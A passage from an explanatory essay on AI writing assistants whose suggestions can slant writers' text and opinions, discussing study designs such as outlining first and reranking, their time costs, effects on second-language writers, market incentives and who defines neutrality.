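Letting the writer go first is the design closest to being tested for its effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues already have a way to lock the AI until the writer has made an outline, a comparison group without AI, and two policy questions on which people disagree. If they slanted the model and asked people before and after writing whether they supported the car ban, they could see whether outlining first protects opinions. Testing reranking would need an equally small addition. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with each proposal before they wrote, so asking again afterwards would show whether more faithful drafts also leave attitudes unchanged.

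### What the changes would cost

Most of these measures slow people down. In *Timing Matters*, people who had to start alone took an average of 711 seconds, compared with 575 for those who had AI from the start. They also produced more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), so they spent slightly less time per idea. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who wrote an outline first and then questioned the AI took 14.2 minutes, almost a minute longer than people who wrote without any AI. A user who wants to finish an email quickly would have no reason to accept the delay. On a contested question, the loss of time may be small, because the assistant in the social media experiment saved little time.

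Restricting AI assistance would take more away from people writing in a second language, since it can make them sound like native speakers. Requiring everyone to write a paragraph alone first would be hardest on them. Limiting help to wording would keep more of the benefit, and an assistant could accept the first outline in the writer's own language. Reranking could also affect these writers, since it reduced how much AI assistance improved clarity.

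People also value AI help enough to accept lower pay for it, according to earlier work cited in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025). Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants while users prefer the more distorting ones. Their experiment doesn't quite show how a market would respond, because writers compared each AI paragraph only with their own, not with another AI's. Some users might choose the more faithful tool if they could see both versions together. Still, a company that cares only about how often people accept its text would not choose reranking.

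### Who decides what is neutral?

Removing a slant requires a standard to measure it against. Reranking uses the writer's own position, so the developer doesn't have to decide what a neutral view of vaccination would be, but someone still has to make other choices. Röttger and colleagues had British readers judge how extreme a text seemed. They based the two penalties on how many writers objected to seeming more extreme and how many objected to seeming more moderate. A campaigner who mainly objects to seeming more moderate would want the opposite weights.

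When a writer is undecided, an AI assistant can't use the writer's position as a standard for which arguments to suggest. It needs another rule, and one option is to suggest equal numbers of arguments for each side. That might suit a question about the death penalty, but on whether vaccines cause autism it would give a false claim as much space as the evidence against it. The developer also decides which questions count as contested and which arguments represent each side. Publishing those rules and letting users change them would at least make the choices visible, though users could then set the assistant to agree with their own views.
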